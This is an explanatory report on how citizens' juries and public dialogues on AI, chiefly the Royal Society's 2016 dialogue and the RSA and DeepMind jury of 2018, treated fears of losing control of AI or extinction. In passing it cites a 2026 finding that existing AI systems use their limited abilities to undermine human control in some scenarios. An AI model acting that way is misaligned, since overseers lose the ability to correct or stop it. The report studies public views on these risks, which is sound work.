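# Which AI risks citizens' juries and public dialogues on AI have discussed

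## What the six exercises were and how their records are read

Citizens' juries and public dialogues on artificial intelligence (AI) are meetings at which members of the public learn about the technology from specialists, discuss it together and say how society should use or govern it. A scientific academy, a regulator, charities, a research institute and a technology company have convened them since 2016. Six of these exercises, five in the United Kingdom and one a series across several countries, have published records of the risks participants discussed.

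Some people who work on AI fear that it could escape human control or cause human extinction. Others worry more about what AI already does, such as making biased decisions and enabling surveillance. The six records can show which of these worries ordinary people take up once they have had time to learn and think, and whether they or the organisers raised the worry about losing control of AI. The records need careful reading because each exercise had a different format, question and editors.

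### Three formats

A citizens' jury is modelled on a courtroom jury. According to Involve's *Citizens' Jury*, it usually has 12 to 24 members, whom the organisers pick by lottery within quotas so that the group resembles the wider population. Over two to seven days, the jurors hear and question witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a side, and then answer a set question by consensus or by vote. The jury that the RSA, a British charity, ran with the AI company DeepMind in 2018 had 29 members, slightly more than usual. The RSA asked them to deliberate on behalf of their community rather than simply give their own opinions.

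Public dialogue is looser. Involve's *Public Dialogue* describes a series of workshops over at least two days, in which anywhere from 30 to hundreds of participants meet scientists and policy makers and discuss what they have heard. Organisers do not normally ask them for specific recommendations. Sciencewise, the British government's programme for such events, set out its principles in *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology* (January 2018 edition). Under these principles, a dialogue should have a clear link to a coming policy decision, but ministers still make the decision. The result is a description of participants' opinions, usually in words other than their own.

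James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised the third format, the Deliberative Poll, in 1988. According to *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, a random sample of the population first answers a questionnaire. Participants then receive balanced briefing papers, discuss the subject in moderated small groups, question competing experts and answer the same questionnaire again. The result is the change in answers between the two rounds. In a 2011 South Korean poll, for example, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. A Deliberative Poll measures such changes, which juries and dialogues do not, but only on questions written in advance.

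The table lists the six exercises and their convenors, the bodies that commissioned or organised them and set their questions. Questions in quotation marks are in the convenor's own words, and the rest are paraphrased. An automated decision system is a computer system that makes decisions about individuals or businesses, or helps people make them. Biometric technologies identify people by bodily features such as the face or voice.

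| Exercise | Convenor | Year | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society dialogue | The Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences | 2016 | What do people think of machine learning (programs that learn from data), before and after they find out about it? |
| RSA and DeepMind jury | The RSA, with DeepMind | 2018 | "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use an automated decision system?" |
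| ICO explainability juries | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, with partners | 2019 | How much accuracy is it worth giving up for an AI system that can explain its decisions? |
| Citizens' Biometrics Council | The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute on data and AI | 2020 | "What is or isn't ok when it comes to the use of biometric technologies?" |
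| People's Panel on AI | Connected by Data, a campaign group | 2023 | What do members of the public want done about AI, after following events around the AI Safety Summit? |
| Meta's Community Forums | Meta, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab | From 2023 | Several; in 2023, "What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?" |

Meta's forums are Deliberative Polls held online, in which participants talk in groups of eight to ten on a platform with an AI moderator. The Citizens' Biometrics Council is harder to classify. *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) reports that the council's 50 members spent 60 hours in workshops and wrote recommendations, much as a jury does, but the organisers wanted the whole range of their conclusions and did not press them to agree.

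### How a risk reaches the published record

None of the questions in the table mentions loss of control or extinction. If a participant believes humans could one day lose control of AI, six things determine whether a reader learns of it: the convenor's question, the briefing material, the discussion, the facilitators' steering, the report and the recommendations.

The question put to participants determines what is on topic. Involve lists "top-down framing of the question" among the weaknesses of citizens' juries and observes that the commissioning body, which in theory stays out of the process, will have driven both the question and the framework. Sciencewise recommends broad framings where they suit, such as asking how the country should provide for its future energy needs before asking whether it should build nuclear power stations. A broad question leaves room for worries that the convenor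 did not foresee, though some can still come up under a narrow one. The Royal Society's dialogue left robotics and employment largely to one side, yet *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), by Ipsos MORI, the research company that ran the workshops, notes that participants spontaneously raised some of the topics outside the dialogue's scope.

Briefing material is everything organisers put before participants: written packs, talks, case studies and experts' answers. It is the easiest way for a risk to enter the discussion, since scheduling a talk on runaway AI ensures that the subject is discussed. Organisers choose this material, usually with some outside check. An independent advisory group assessed the RSA's materials. For the Biometrics Council, the Ada Lovelace Institute researched the evidence and the speakers, and a group of experts advised on balance. Peppin also describes how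 members of the public could influence the Council's agenda in advance. People from minority ethnic groups, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people met separately before the main workshops and told the organisers which concerns the Council should consider.

The briefing for a Deliberative Poll is more structured. Fishkin and Luskin describe papers that set out the arguments for and against specific policy proposals. A risk easily enters the discussion if one of the proposals is meant to address it. Otherwise, a participant or expert has to raise it.

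During the discussion, participants can add what they know from work, the news or films, and jurors can ask for further witnesses. The experts on the question panels at Meta's forums are there to present new trade-offs and correct misinformation, so their answers may introduce a danger that nobody had thought of or persuade a group to drop a fear as groundless.

Facilitators steer these discussions. The Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed the citizens' jury, wants moderators to keep talk open enough for jurors to express themselves freely and focused enough to address the question. This is sensible advice, but following it can leave little time for worries outside the question. Involve calls public dialogue extremely reliant on the skills of facilitators. In juries, facilitators also help to frame the recommendations. Little of this steering is recorded, so a reader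 can seldom tell whether participants dropped a subject or a facilitator closed it.

Then somebody writes the report and chooses what to include. The recommendations, if there are any, come last. When a jury decides by consensus or majority, its recommendations can easily leave out a fear that three of its 24 members hold. The Biometrics Council made this less likely by having several small groups write statements, which the Ada Lovelace Institute grouped by theme and published in full, in the members' own words.

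### What counts as loss of control or extinction risk

Loss of control means AI systems acting so that people can no longer direct, correct or stop them. Specialists define it similarly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which is that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That review's advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. When the review came out in February 2026, Computer Weekly reported its judgement that AI systems could not yet cause this and that there was too little evidence to say when or how they might. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had cited evidence that existing systems do use their limited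 abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios.

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI brings about the end of humanity. It is narrower than loss of control, because people could lose control permanently and still survive, marginalised, in a world they no longer run, as a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out. In September 2026, Brown reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people in the AI industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. This is good evidence of alarm inside the industry, but not of how likely extinction is.

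Workshop participants do not define their terms, and specialists do not always do so either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes work on the subject for often failing to explain what control is, or what exactly people lose when they lose it. Sorting remarks therefore requires a rule. This report uses its own throughout, and no convenor applied it. The rule starts with what the speaker is worried about. The three examples are invented.

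- *Extinction or takeover.* The speaker names the end of humanity or rule by machines. At a workshop on hospital scans, a man says that computers will eventually decide they can manage without people.
- *Control over self-learning, general or malicious AI.* The speaker doubts that people could keep hold of such a system, but names no catastrophe. At a session on tutoring software, a woman asks who could switch the program off if it went on teaching itself.
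- *Human oversight of decisions.* The speaker wants a person to check or make an individual decision. A juror says that a loan officer should read every refusal before the bank sends the letter.

The juror's remark does not count as a mention of loss of control. The juror is worried about a wrong decision by software that the bank could stop at any moment. We class that worry as a present harm, meaning a harm from AI already in use, such as bias, surveillance or lost jobs. People use similar words for both kinds of worry. They say they want "a human in control" when they mean a doctor who looks at the scan, and anyone who took such phrases at face value would find fear of runaway machines nearly everywhere.

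The count leaves out the juror who wanted a person to check loan decisions, because that request alone doesn't show that the juror was worried about society losing control of AI, and the count is meant to find out whether participants were. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control to include people passively ceding it as well as systems actively undermining it, and a society might cede control gradually through unchecked decisions like these. Anyone who sees human checks as the first defence against this would include the juror and get a higher total.

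Each counted mention also has a source and an outcome. If the organisers' pack already described software that nobody could switch off, the mention by the woman at the tutoring session is supplied, meaning that the risk first appeared in the briefing material. If nothing in the pack, the talks or the experts' answers touched on it, her mention is participant-raised. If the published record doesn't show which it was, the source is unclear, as will often be the case because few reports give the order in which things came up. "Participant-raised" refers only to what happened in the room, since the woman may well have got the idea from a film.

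A participant's worry may appear in the recommendations, only in the body of the report, or nowhere, so participants may still have raised a risk that is absent from the record. Public dialogues often produce no recommendations. Where an exercise has none, its closing findings are used instead, or the survey results if it was a Deliberative Poll.

### Why a report is not a transcript

Ipsos MORI is unusually open about the limits of its report on the Royal Society's workshops. It explains that qualitative research helps explain why people hold a view, not how many hold it. The report therefore describes how strongly participants felt about a point rather than how many expressed it. Words such as "a few" and "many" are a rough guide to frequency, and any proportions are only indicative. An idea that participants repeat often may not be what drives their opinions, and analysis may show that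 a view held by only a minority is the important one. The researchers chose quotations that express either a strong feeling of the whole group or the strong views of a smaller part of it.

One quotation about machines taking over is therefore firm evidence that one person said it, but very little evidence about the other people at the table. A report's failure to mention the subject is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the writers did not think the subject worth reporting. Nobody may have raised it, or somebody may have raised it once and the group dismissed it.

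The other convenors' records have the same limits to varying degrees. The RSA did not admit outside observers, for reasons of space and the jurors' comfort, and planned to base its summary on its own staff's notes. Peppin took quotations from workshop transcripts, trimming repetition and filler, and warns that the findings chapter is the Ada Lovelace Institute's interpretation. Only the members' quoted words and their recommendations represent the Council definitively. Transcripts are better than notes for tracing a rare remark, because a note-taker records only what seems worth writing down.

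A group of this size also cannot statistically represent a country. The RSA makes no such claim for its 29 jurors and compares them to a criminal jury, whose value lies in informed deliberation. Meta lists three forums on generative AI and AI agents for 2023 to 2025, each with between 503 and 1,545 participants. These come closer to statistical representation, and their before-and-after surveys measure how many participants hold a given view, but only on the questions asked. If no question covers losing control of AI, the percentages would not show that worry even if a thousand participants shared it. A reader would have to look for it in the summaries of the small-group discussions, which have the same problems of selection.

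## The Royal Society dialogue of 2016: eight uses of machine learning

The Royal Society, the earliest of the six convenors, set out to learn what the British public thought of machine learning. Between 22 January and 8 February 2016, Ipsos MORI interviewed 978 people aged 15 and over in their homes. Only 9% knew the term, but 89% had heard of at least one of eight uses that the interviewers described, most often speech recognition and driverless vehicles.

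The survey recorded first reactions. Discussion began in March, when 28 people in London and 27 in Birmingham each met for a Friday evening and a Saturday. Two smaller groups met for an evening each, one in Oxford with ten people who were comfortable with technology, and one in Huddersfield with eight who relied heavily on services such as the NHS and employment support. The worries of these 73 people matter most here. The Royal Society's *Machine learning*, a short public summary from April 2017, notes that members of the project's expert working group joined the discussions. Anything these experts told participants was also briefing material, but the Ipsos MORI report does not describe it.

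Finally, 244 people signed up to an online community, which held five weeks of activities over three months. Members tested the Royal Society's draft animations and infographics and discussed their concerns in more depth. Most had volunteered through an online recruitment company, so they were probably keener on the subject than the average person.

### A menu of uses

Experts settled the scope before any member of the public took part. According to Robohub's *UK Royal Society wants to hear your thoughts on machine learning*, a core group met over the summer of 2015 to develop it, and the project was to focus on uses that already existed or were five to ten years away. Fears about a distant superintelligence were therefore outside the project's scope.

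Within that horizon, workshop participants discussed eight uses through case studies.

| Use | What participants discussed | Their main worries |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Cancer screening; voice analysis to detect Parkinson's disease or mental illness | Losing contact with a human doctor; wrong mental health diagnoses |
| Social care | Robots that do chores, lift patients or help them wash | Loss of human contact |
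| Marketing | Adverts tailored to past behaviour | Manipulation and loss of privacy |
| Transport | Driverless cars that can override the driver | Accidents |
| Finance | Fraud detection; warnings before a purchase when money is short | Banks dictating how people spend |
| Crime | Predicting where crimes will happen | Stereotyping of particular groups |
| Education | Lessons tailored to each student | Narrowing children's choices too early |
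| Art | Poems written by an algorithm | Machines intruding on something human |

Participants then placed the uses on a chart of social value against social risk. Health diagnosis had the most support, driverless cars seemed the most dangerous, and most people found machine-written poetry harmless but pointless. Participants judged risk largely by whether somebody could get physically hurt, so they tended to rate machines that moved as riskier than software on a screen.

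The case studies helped participants discuss particular uses of machine learning but made it hard to discuss the technology in general. When the conversation turned to ethics and regulation at the end of the events, participants struggled to reach an overall view. Ipsos MORI says this was partly because the case studies had accustomed them to judging one use at a time. Loss of control is a general worry. Hardly anybody fears that a cancer scanner will escape human control, and a participant who feared that some future machine might do so had no relevant case study to discuss.

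Besides robotics and employment, the organisers largely left out drones and automated decisions within government. The survey's eight uses had included robots that make their own decisions and that armed forces can use. Respondents judged this use the most harshly, with 48% saying its risks outweighed its benefits and 22% saying the reverse. They may have been thinking of dead civilians or of robots that nobody could call off, but the survey did not record their reasons. Workshops might have brought such reasons out, but the organisers replaced military robots and speech recognition with education and art, so the dialogue passed over the use most likely to lead to talk of control.

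The choice of "machine learning" as the subject probably also affected which risks participants discussed. Many first pictured robots that could learn. Some rejected the whole idea, including a person in Birmingham who insisted that there was "no way a computer can learn to make its own decisions". After further discussion, most were clear that machine learning, which is one branch of artificial intelligence (AI), is not the same as AI. Because people know the murderous computers in films as AI, some participants may have concluded that these were off the subject.

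### Harm, replacement, depersonalisation and restriction

Ipsos MORI sorted the participants' concerns into four kinds of risk: that the technology could harm, replace, depersonalise or restrict them.

Participants mainly used "harm" to mean accidents and errors. They wanted driverless cars to pass tests on icy roads, in heavy rain and with objects appearing suddenly, and they usually wanted an experienced consultant to check a machine's diagnoses. The Birmingham group compared a year with 1,000 road deaths caused by human drivers to a year with 500 caused by malfunctioning driverless cars. Many of them thought halving the deaths was not enough and wanted an assurance that there would be no accidents at all. Some also saw a difficulty specific to machines that learn, which is that they do so partly from mistakes. One Londoner asked, "How will it learn without having the accident?"

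Concerns about replacement covered lost jobs, discussed below, and lost skills. People already rely on their phones to navigate and store numbers. Some participants feared that society would permanently lose the ability to question information and reach its own conclusions, and would be helpless if the technology then broke down.

Participants feared two kinds of depersonalisation. Some feared losing activities they loved, such as poetry, which one person in Birmingham said had saved them, or driving for pleasure. Others feared services with no human staff. One group imagined that visiting the family doctor would mean going to a room with a computer, typing in symptoms and receiving a diagnosis.

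The concern about restriction began with participants' doubt that a machine could ever understand an individual. They feared it would generalise instead, give people the wrong label and limit their options. A participant in Oxford thought that if a machine labelled someone as depressed, the label would affect their career and even their driving licence. Others feared that schools would steer children towards one career from an early age. The organisers prompted some of this discussion by explaining statistical stereotyping with the example of a photo-tagging system that had learned mostly from pictures of white people, but participants had already begun to worry about wrong labels on their own.

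The Royal Society's public summary kept all four risks but made the last one, restriction, milder. Its example is a consumer steered towards one type of product or service, which is much less serious than a diagnosis that ruins a career, so someone who read only the summary would think the concern was about online shopping.

### Job loss, which was not on the agenda

Participants kept returning to employment. They recalled how automation had eliminated jobs in car factories, and feared worse from machine learning because it could spread to every industry at once. Someone in Oxford pointed to supermarket self-checkouts and electronic tickets on London's transport. Another participant in the same group described mortgage advisers who merely type a customer's details into an algorithm and read out the results, which raised the prospect of unemployment in the professions. A Londoner said that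 everybody in the room was thinking about losing their job. Ipsos MORI found that people of different ages, social backgrounds and work histories shared this fear, and that many worried about their own jobs as well as other people's.

Replacement is one of the four risks in the report, and both the closing findings and the Royal Society's summary mention the threat to jobs. The Royal Society's evidence on this fear came mostly from the workshops. The survey had no question about employment, so there is no figure for how many people in the country shared the fear.

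Both the case studies and participants' own experience made job loss an easy topic to raise. None of the case studies was about unemployment, but most showed a machine doing a job that people do, such as driving, nursing, teaching or policing. Participants had also seen this happen in their own supermarkets. Job loss counts as participant-raised under the rule for sorting mentions, although the case studies came close to raising it. By contrast, no case study pointed towards machines escaping control, and nobody had seen that happen.

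Still, the final findings did include a subject that was not on the agenda. If participants had feared takeover as widely and strongly as they feared for their jobs, it would almost certainly have appeared in a report of nearly 90 pages that quotes them freely. The fear was therefore probably not widespread in these groups, though a few people may have held it.

### The remarks nearest to loss of control

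Ipsos MORI reports that every group had a small but vocal element who suspected that governments and businesses wanted more control over people and would get it by replacing disobedient humans with obedient machines. One of them, a participant in London, said, "Machines do what they're told and human beings don't always do what they're told," and predicted that "anyone who speaks out against the system will be sent off by a machine".

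This is a fear of people using AI to control others. It assumes the robot does exactly as it is told, since one that had escaped control would be useless to the government the speaker had in mind. Similarly, a small number of participants thought predictive policing would lead towards a police state, and someone in Oxford called supermarket recommendations "Big Brother stuff". These are serious political worries, but none of them counts as a mention of loss of control.

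A second Londoner complained that "we're giving our responsibilities away to machines". The speaker went on to name the consequences as fewer skills and higher unemployment, so the worry belongs with replacement, though out of context the remark sounds like a warning about humanity surrendering its place. The narrower rule therefore excludes it. Someone who follows the Singapore Consensus and includes the passive ceding of control might still count it, particularly alongside the fear of losing the ability to think for ourselves.

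Ipsos MORI reports that some participants focused on broad risks to society, "including relinquishing control to machines". This is harder to classify, because the wording is Ipsos MORI's own and no quotation shows what the participants had in mind. The idea returns in the findings from the online community, where handing control or a decision to a machine seemed to distinguish the risks of machine learning from everyday ones. One member wrote that people weigh up risks for themselves all day long, whereas with machine learning "we don't know how well the machine does it" or what data it has used. That is a worry about decisions nobody can inspect. If the people in the workshops meant the same thing, they wanted human oversight of decisions. They may have meant something larger, but the phrase is too vague to count as evidence of that.

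One remark does count as a concern about control over self-learning AI. During a discussion of whether machines could behave ethically, a participant in Birmingham asked what would happen if people taught a machine ethics and it then went on teaching itself: "might it not transform the ethics into something you didn't expect?" The participant didn't mention a catastrophe or a takeover, but did question whether a self-learning system would keep to what its makers intended, which is close to what people who work on AI safety worry about. This possibility doesn't appear in the published case studies, so the participant may well have thought of it unaided. But the record of the session doesn't show what the facilitators or experts had just said, so the source of the idea is unclear.

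Participants mostly responded to such doubts by asking for a human to be involved. A Londoner could not see how anyone could "give a robot free rein" while people still disagreed about ethics. Participants generally preferred machines that did not act completely independently, partly because, with enough human input, any mistake would be a human mistake for which some person or organisation could answer. In the survey, only 3% said they would hold the machine itself most responsible when something went wrong.

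The survey also tested how much a human check reassures people. Half the respondents imagined a computer investing their retirement savings without anyone's approval, and 73% of them were uncomfortable with it. The other half were told that an adviser would approve each investment, and 62% of them were uncomfortable. The question was about pensions and did not address whether society could lose control of AI.

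### Takeover, science fiction and the younger generation

No quotation or finding in the Ipsos MORI report mentions human extinction or machines ruling people. When machines "take over", as they do at several points in the report, they take over jobs, caring for children and old people, or a pastime such as driving. Science fiction appears once, in the survey, as an example of entertainment from which respondents might have heard about machine learning. Of those who knew at least one use, 21% had heard about it through entertainment of some kind and 75% through mainstream media. So some participants probably had robot films in mind, but news was a much more common source.

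A man in Birmingham came closest to expressing a general fear of machines. Summing up his group's feeling, he said people don't understand what these machines do, "so we think they're a threat", and he blamed poor communication with the public. His explanation fits much of what the others said. Participants tended to regard the technology as neutral and to ask who was using it and why. They assumed that experts understood the algorithms and that nobody would keep using one that did not work. "I don't know how to fly an aeroplane, but I trust the pilot," another person in Birmingham said. People who think this way will look for danger in the motives of companies and governments before looking for it in the machine. Many also doubted that the machines worked well, including a Londoner who had lost faith in machine learning because of the autocorrect on her phone.

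The online community discussed control in a more literal sense, because the organisers gave them a case study about cars that might override the driver's controls and brake. Members were almost twice as uncomfortable about travelling in a driverless car or taxi as about driving a car that could override them. But when they discussed what would ease their concerns about machine learning, one suggestion was that humans should be able to override the machine and take control at any time. Specialists in loss of control want this too, but here the request arose from talk of crashes, misdiagnoses and neglected children, which makes it a request for human oversight.

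In October 2017 Ipsos MORI published *Digital Natives*, a supplement on younger people by Daniel Cameron and Kelly Maguire. The findings came up the following month at a meeting on machine learning. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's summary of the meeting (2017), young people typically understood machine learning intuitively, but their responses covered the same range as everyone else's, from comfort with new technology to concern that it challenged ideas of what it means to be human. The summary is too brief to show whether any of them spoke of machines getting out of control, and at most it suggests that growing up with the technology had not given them new fears.

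Claire Craig's slides for the same meeting, also from the Foundation for Science and Technology (2017), do contain the question "Who is in control?" It appears in a list of questions people ask about innovation in general, along with who benefits, who pays and whom to trust. In that context, it is about which people are in charge.

### What reached the Royal Society's recommendations

The participants wrote no recommendations. According to the closing findings, they were uneasy about machines deciding for themselves when the stakes are high, and wanted people to stay involved as a check. The Birmingham question, the single counted mention, appears only in the body of the report. The closing findings suggest nearly the opposite, because participants thought of machines as working within a logical framework, even one that develops as the algorithm learns.

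The Royal Society did not pass anything like it on to specialists either. *People and machines*, the abstract of a talk to machine learning researchers about the dialogue, says that people's key questions are why the technology is used, for what purpose, and who gains or loses by it. This is a fair summary of what most participants cared about.

The Royal Society's main report on machine learning, published in 2017, called for informed public debate about what people want from the technology and for a new framework to govern data. Questions about particular uses should go to the sector concerned, according to the announcement on Robohub, *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society*. The Foundation for Science and Technology summarises the same advice as making rules for areas such as transport, not for machine learning as a whole. This fits well with the public's opinions,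 which changed from one case study to the next, although the organisers had divided the subject into case studies. The possibility that a machine might rewrite its own ethics belongs to no particular sector, so under this advice no regulator would have been responsible for considering it.

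## The RSA and DeepMind jury of 2018: automated decisions

The Royal Society's dialogue produced only one remark about keeping control of a machine that teaches itself. Two years later, the RSA's jurors asked about the subject repeatedly. Under the rule for sorting mentions, six of the 13 technical questions the RSA printed from the jury concern control, general intelligence, unintended learning or malicious AI, and one of them mentions the Terminator. Yet none of the seven conditions at the front of the RSA's final report addresses these topics.

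### Four days and 24 witnesses

The jury met on 12 and 13 May, 2 June and 13 October 2018, according to the RSA's final report, *Democratising decisions about technology* (October 2019). Between 25 and 29 people from England and Wales took part at different times. The RSA asked a recruitment agency for equal numbers of men and women, at least 20% from minority ethnic groups, at least 20% with a disability, and a mix of people who felt positive, neutral and negative about AI. A juror who came to every session earned £355.

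Over the four days, the jurors questioned 24 expert witnesses. RSA staff wrote a summary after each session and read it back at the start of the next so that the jurors could correct it. The final report is based on these summaries. The RSA concedes that its own facilitators condensed what people had said, and suggests that another jury might keep its own records.

The RSA also ran two workshops on police use of facial recognition, each lasting about two hours. Just over 20 young people from Black, Asian and minority ethnic backgrounds took part in total, mostly men. One workshop took place at Goldsmiths in November 2018 and the other at Hackney Community College in February 2019. The RSA reasoned that in a jury that mirrors the whole population, the rest of the group would probably have drowned out these participants' experience.

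### From the ethics of AI to automated decisions

The jurors had to say under what conditions, if any, it is appropriate to use an automated decision system (ADS), such as a program that helps an employer choose whom to interview. The RSA had started with the ethics of AI in general and narrowed the topic to this question in several steps.

When the RSA first announced the project, it planned juries on criminal justice and democratic debate. It gave examples of existing uses: American courts that used algorithms to help set bail, and political adverts tailored to voters' psychological profiles. In the project's first report, *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2018), Balaram, Greenham and Leonard listed five ethical issues. The first was AI safety, which they defined as ensuring that autonomous systems do not inadvertently harm society. The others were malicious use, personal data, accountability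 for algorithms, and social and economic effects. They also mentioned self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which raise the question of how much power over human life to give AI. They wrote that all of these topics could have made a good public dialogue, but they chose automated decision systems, mainly because public bodies were starting to adopt them.

The RSA says it agreed this focus with its advisory group, whose nine members included a philosopher, an anthropologist, a law professor and the research director of a Samsung AI laboratory. Balaram and colleagues picked three issues with ADS for the jury: whether people can understand the systems, whether anyone is accountable for them, and whether they are fair. They drew these partly from a YouGov survey of about 2,000 adults in April 2018, which asked people to choose the two problems with ADS that worried them most. The most common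 choice was AI's lack of empathy (61%), while 22% chose job losses and only 1% chose "other". Losing control of AI was not among the six problems listed, so the survey could hardly have shown that people worried about it.

The RSA's *The ethics of ceding more power to machines* (2018), a blog post that accompanied the first report, nevertheless argued that people's fears stemmed from a sense that society is giving AI too much power, "regardless of the reality", though the respondents had complained about missing empathy and about officials who hide behind a computer. The phrase "regardless of the reality" suggests that the RSA already suspected the fear was exaggerated.

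There is a good case for narrowing the subject. Involve's *How to stimulate effective public engagement on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2019) reports on three roundtables that Involve held with DeepMind for academics, AI businesses and engagement specialists. Participants concluded that talking about AI broadly makes for a "diffuse and unfocused" conversation, and recommended specific topics such as credit scores or facial recognition. They also listed present AI versus AI's future potential among the choices that organisers have to make. The RSA chose present AI. Twenty-nine people can say something useful about a police risk score in four days, but probably less about machines that do not exist yet. Organisers who make this choice should not expect to learn much about the future from the jury's conclusions.

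The words "if any" in the question allowed jurors to answer that no conditions would make such systems acceptable. But Balaram and colleagues wrote that the jury would consider what regulators and other agencies could do to keep the systems transparent, fair and accountable, not whether to use them at all.

### DeepMind's part

DeepMind paid for the jury. In Annex B of the final report, the RSA says that the company commissioned the jury but "played no role in the process of devising or delivering" it. This differs somewhat from the original announcement, in which the RSA said that the two organisations would "co-produce" a series of events, but that the RSA would run the juries. The plan may have changed, or the joint work may have concerned other events. When asked about commercial influence, the RSA said that its advisory board would be independent of DeepMind and its owner, Google.

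The published record contains no evidence that DeepMind kept frightening subjects off the jury's agenda, though the suspicion is natural because an AI company benefits if the public grows more comfortable with AI. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017), which announced the unit that funded the jury, started from the premise that all uses of AI "should remain under meaningful human control" and said that working out what this means would take rigorous research. Several jurors later asked how anyone would keep AI under such control.

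### Six questions about control

Jurors began the first session by talking about how they make decisions themselves, such as which bank to use or whether an elderly parent should move into residential care. Then Jess Montgomery, a policy adviser at the Royal Society, explained the main terms. She told them that an algorithm is like a recipe, and that programmers used to write out every step. With machine learning, the computer uses data to work out how to solve a problem.

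Box 4 of the final report lists the technical questions that followed. Seven are about terminology, how training works, biased or outdated data, hacking and jobs. The other six are in the table below. The RSA does not print an answer beside each question, so the last column gives the closest thing to a reply from elsewhere in the report.

| What the juror asked | Kind of worry | Nearest reply |
|---|---|---|
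| Does someone write a program at the beginning, or how else do we keep control? | Control over self-learning AI | Organisations should be clear about what people do control, such as the training data |
| AI is expert at one thing now, but will its intelligence become wider? | General AI | Human-level systems are at least decades away and may be impossible |
| How far will they take machine learning, and will it be "Terminator-style"? | Takeover | The same |
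| What if it learns in a way nobody intended? | Control over self-learning AI | Testing, monitoring and audits |
| Can you stop it learning at some point, so as to keep control? | Control over self-learning AI | Training on new data stops when the system is tested before use |
| What can stop AI from becoming malicious, or people from using it maliciously? | Malicious AI | Data protection law and security against hackers, which address only the second half |

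Six out of 13 is a striking share, but the RSA chose which questions to print. One juror could have asked several of them, and nobody recorded how many others agreed. Some of the six are also weaker evidence than others. The juror who asked whether AI's intelligence would become wider may have been curious rather than afraid, and the RSA may have added the words about control in the first question, which are in brackets. A stricter reader might count only four. Still, at least one juror asked directly whether you could stop a system learning in order to keep control of it, which is very close to what specialists mean by the problem.

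The juror's question about the Terminator falls under AI takeover, because in the films the machines try to wipe out humanity. Nothing else in the RSA's report comes close to discussing extinction, though the juror may have meant only armed robots.

The source is clear for only one of the six. The question about wider intelligence refers by name to Montgomery's statement that AI is expert at one thing, so the organisers supplied that subject. The source of the others is uncertain because the RSA published little of what the 24 witnesses said. But the published briefing contains no warning about losing control, and a policy adviser seems unlikely to have brought up the Terminator. The jurors probably raised these worries themselves, after hearing that machines now learn without step-by-step instructions.

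The RSA treats this partly as a problem of comprehension. Some jurors, particularly older ones, found it hard to get past the idea that machines no longer need programming, and "struggled" because they could not imagine how people would keep control of self-learning systems. One could equally say that these jurors understood the issue, since it is reasonable to ask how people will enforce a system's rules if nobody writes them.

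Some other remarks sound similar but do not count. One disadvantage of ADS that jurors listed was that corrupt governments could use it to control or manipulate populations. The danger there, as with the Londoner in the Royal Society's dialogue who expected machines to remove dissidents, is a government misusing a system that does what it is told. Another juror raised a question about discrimination, asking what would happen if a machine learned that left-handed people were more likely to default on loans.

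### How the fear of general AI eased

In a short account of AI's prospects, Montgomery told the jurors that machine learning is narrow, meaning that each system does a specific task. Montgomery said experts thought that systems with the full range of human abilities were "at least decades away", and that it was not clear anyone would ever be able to build them.

Later the jurors tried some narrow AI. They used AutoDraw, which guesses what a person is sketching, and the voice assistant Siri, and they read a chapter of Harry Potter composed with a predictive text keyboard. The organisers wanted to show what AI could be used for, but they noticed that some jurors also became less afraid of general AI once they saw how hard it was to perfect even one narrow application.

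Reading a computer's attempt at Harry Potter is unlikely to make anyone worry about the end of the world. But the exercise showed what a few products could do in 2018, and the jurors had asked what AI would do later. Within five years, chatbots that also work by predicting the next piece of text were writing fluent prose, translating and producing computer code. That doesn't make them dangerous, but the demonstration was poor evidence of what AI would later be able to do.

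Jurors also kept returning to jobs. The RSA calls anxiety about machines displacing workers "pervasive throughout", and says some jurors needed constant reassurance that ADS would support people at work rather than replace them. The jury question hung on the wall throughout the sessions, and when talk of jobs went on too long, facilitators brought jurors back to the question by reminding them of their duty to answer it. The RSA recommends that others do the same, and that they hold an early session on jobs to contain the discussion.

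No comparable passage describes facilitators cutting short a discussion of control. They may have done so, since the question on the wall excluded runaway AI at least as firmly as it excluded unemployment. But steering cannot fully explain why the jurors' questions about control led to nothing as direct as the condition on jobs. The jurors were steered away from unemployment too, and the body of the report still includes their condition that there should be policies to protect people against unemployment caused by ADS.

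The RSA concluded that its process "seemed to assuage some of the more alarmist concerns around ADS" and brought out subtler ones about transparency and explanation. Balaram and colleagues had planned to survey the jurors to see what difference the dialogue made, but the final report contains no survey results, so it is unclear how many jurors were alarmed in May and how many still were in October. One juror said afterwards that learning more had left them with "more questions and uncertainty".

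### Whether the briefing informed jurors or closed the question

On a favourable reading, the jurors arrived with ideas from films, learned how the technology worked and turned to more realistic problems. Much supports this reading. The systems they considered were narrow. A program that sorts arrestees into three groups is not going to seize power, and jurors who spent the four days worrying about that would have had less time to notice that it used people's postcodes. Montgomery came from an academy of sciences, not a company with a commercial interest, and the advisory group had helped to choose the witnesses.

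The less favourable reading is that one confident answer settled a question on which specialists disagreed. In its table of good practice, the RSA says that witnesses should represent the spectrum of key perspectives on the issues under discussion. It met this standard reasonably well for ADS. General AI was not officially under discussion, so nobody arranged a spectrum of views on it, but the jurors still heard one view. None of the witnesses identified in the report came to speak about AI safety. The RSA knew where to find people who took the jurors' questions seriously, since Balaram and colleagues had put AI safety first in their list and had cited work by OpenAI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

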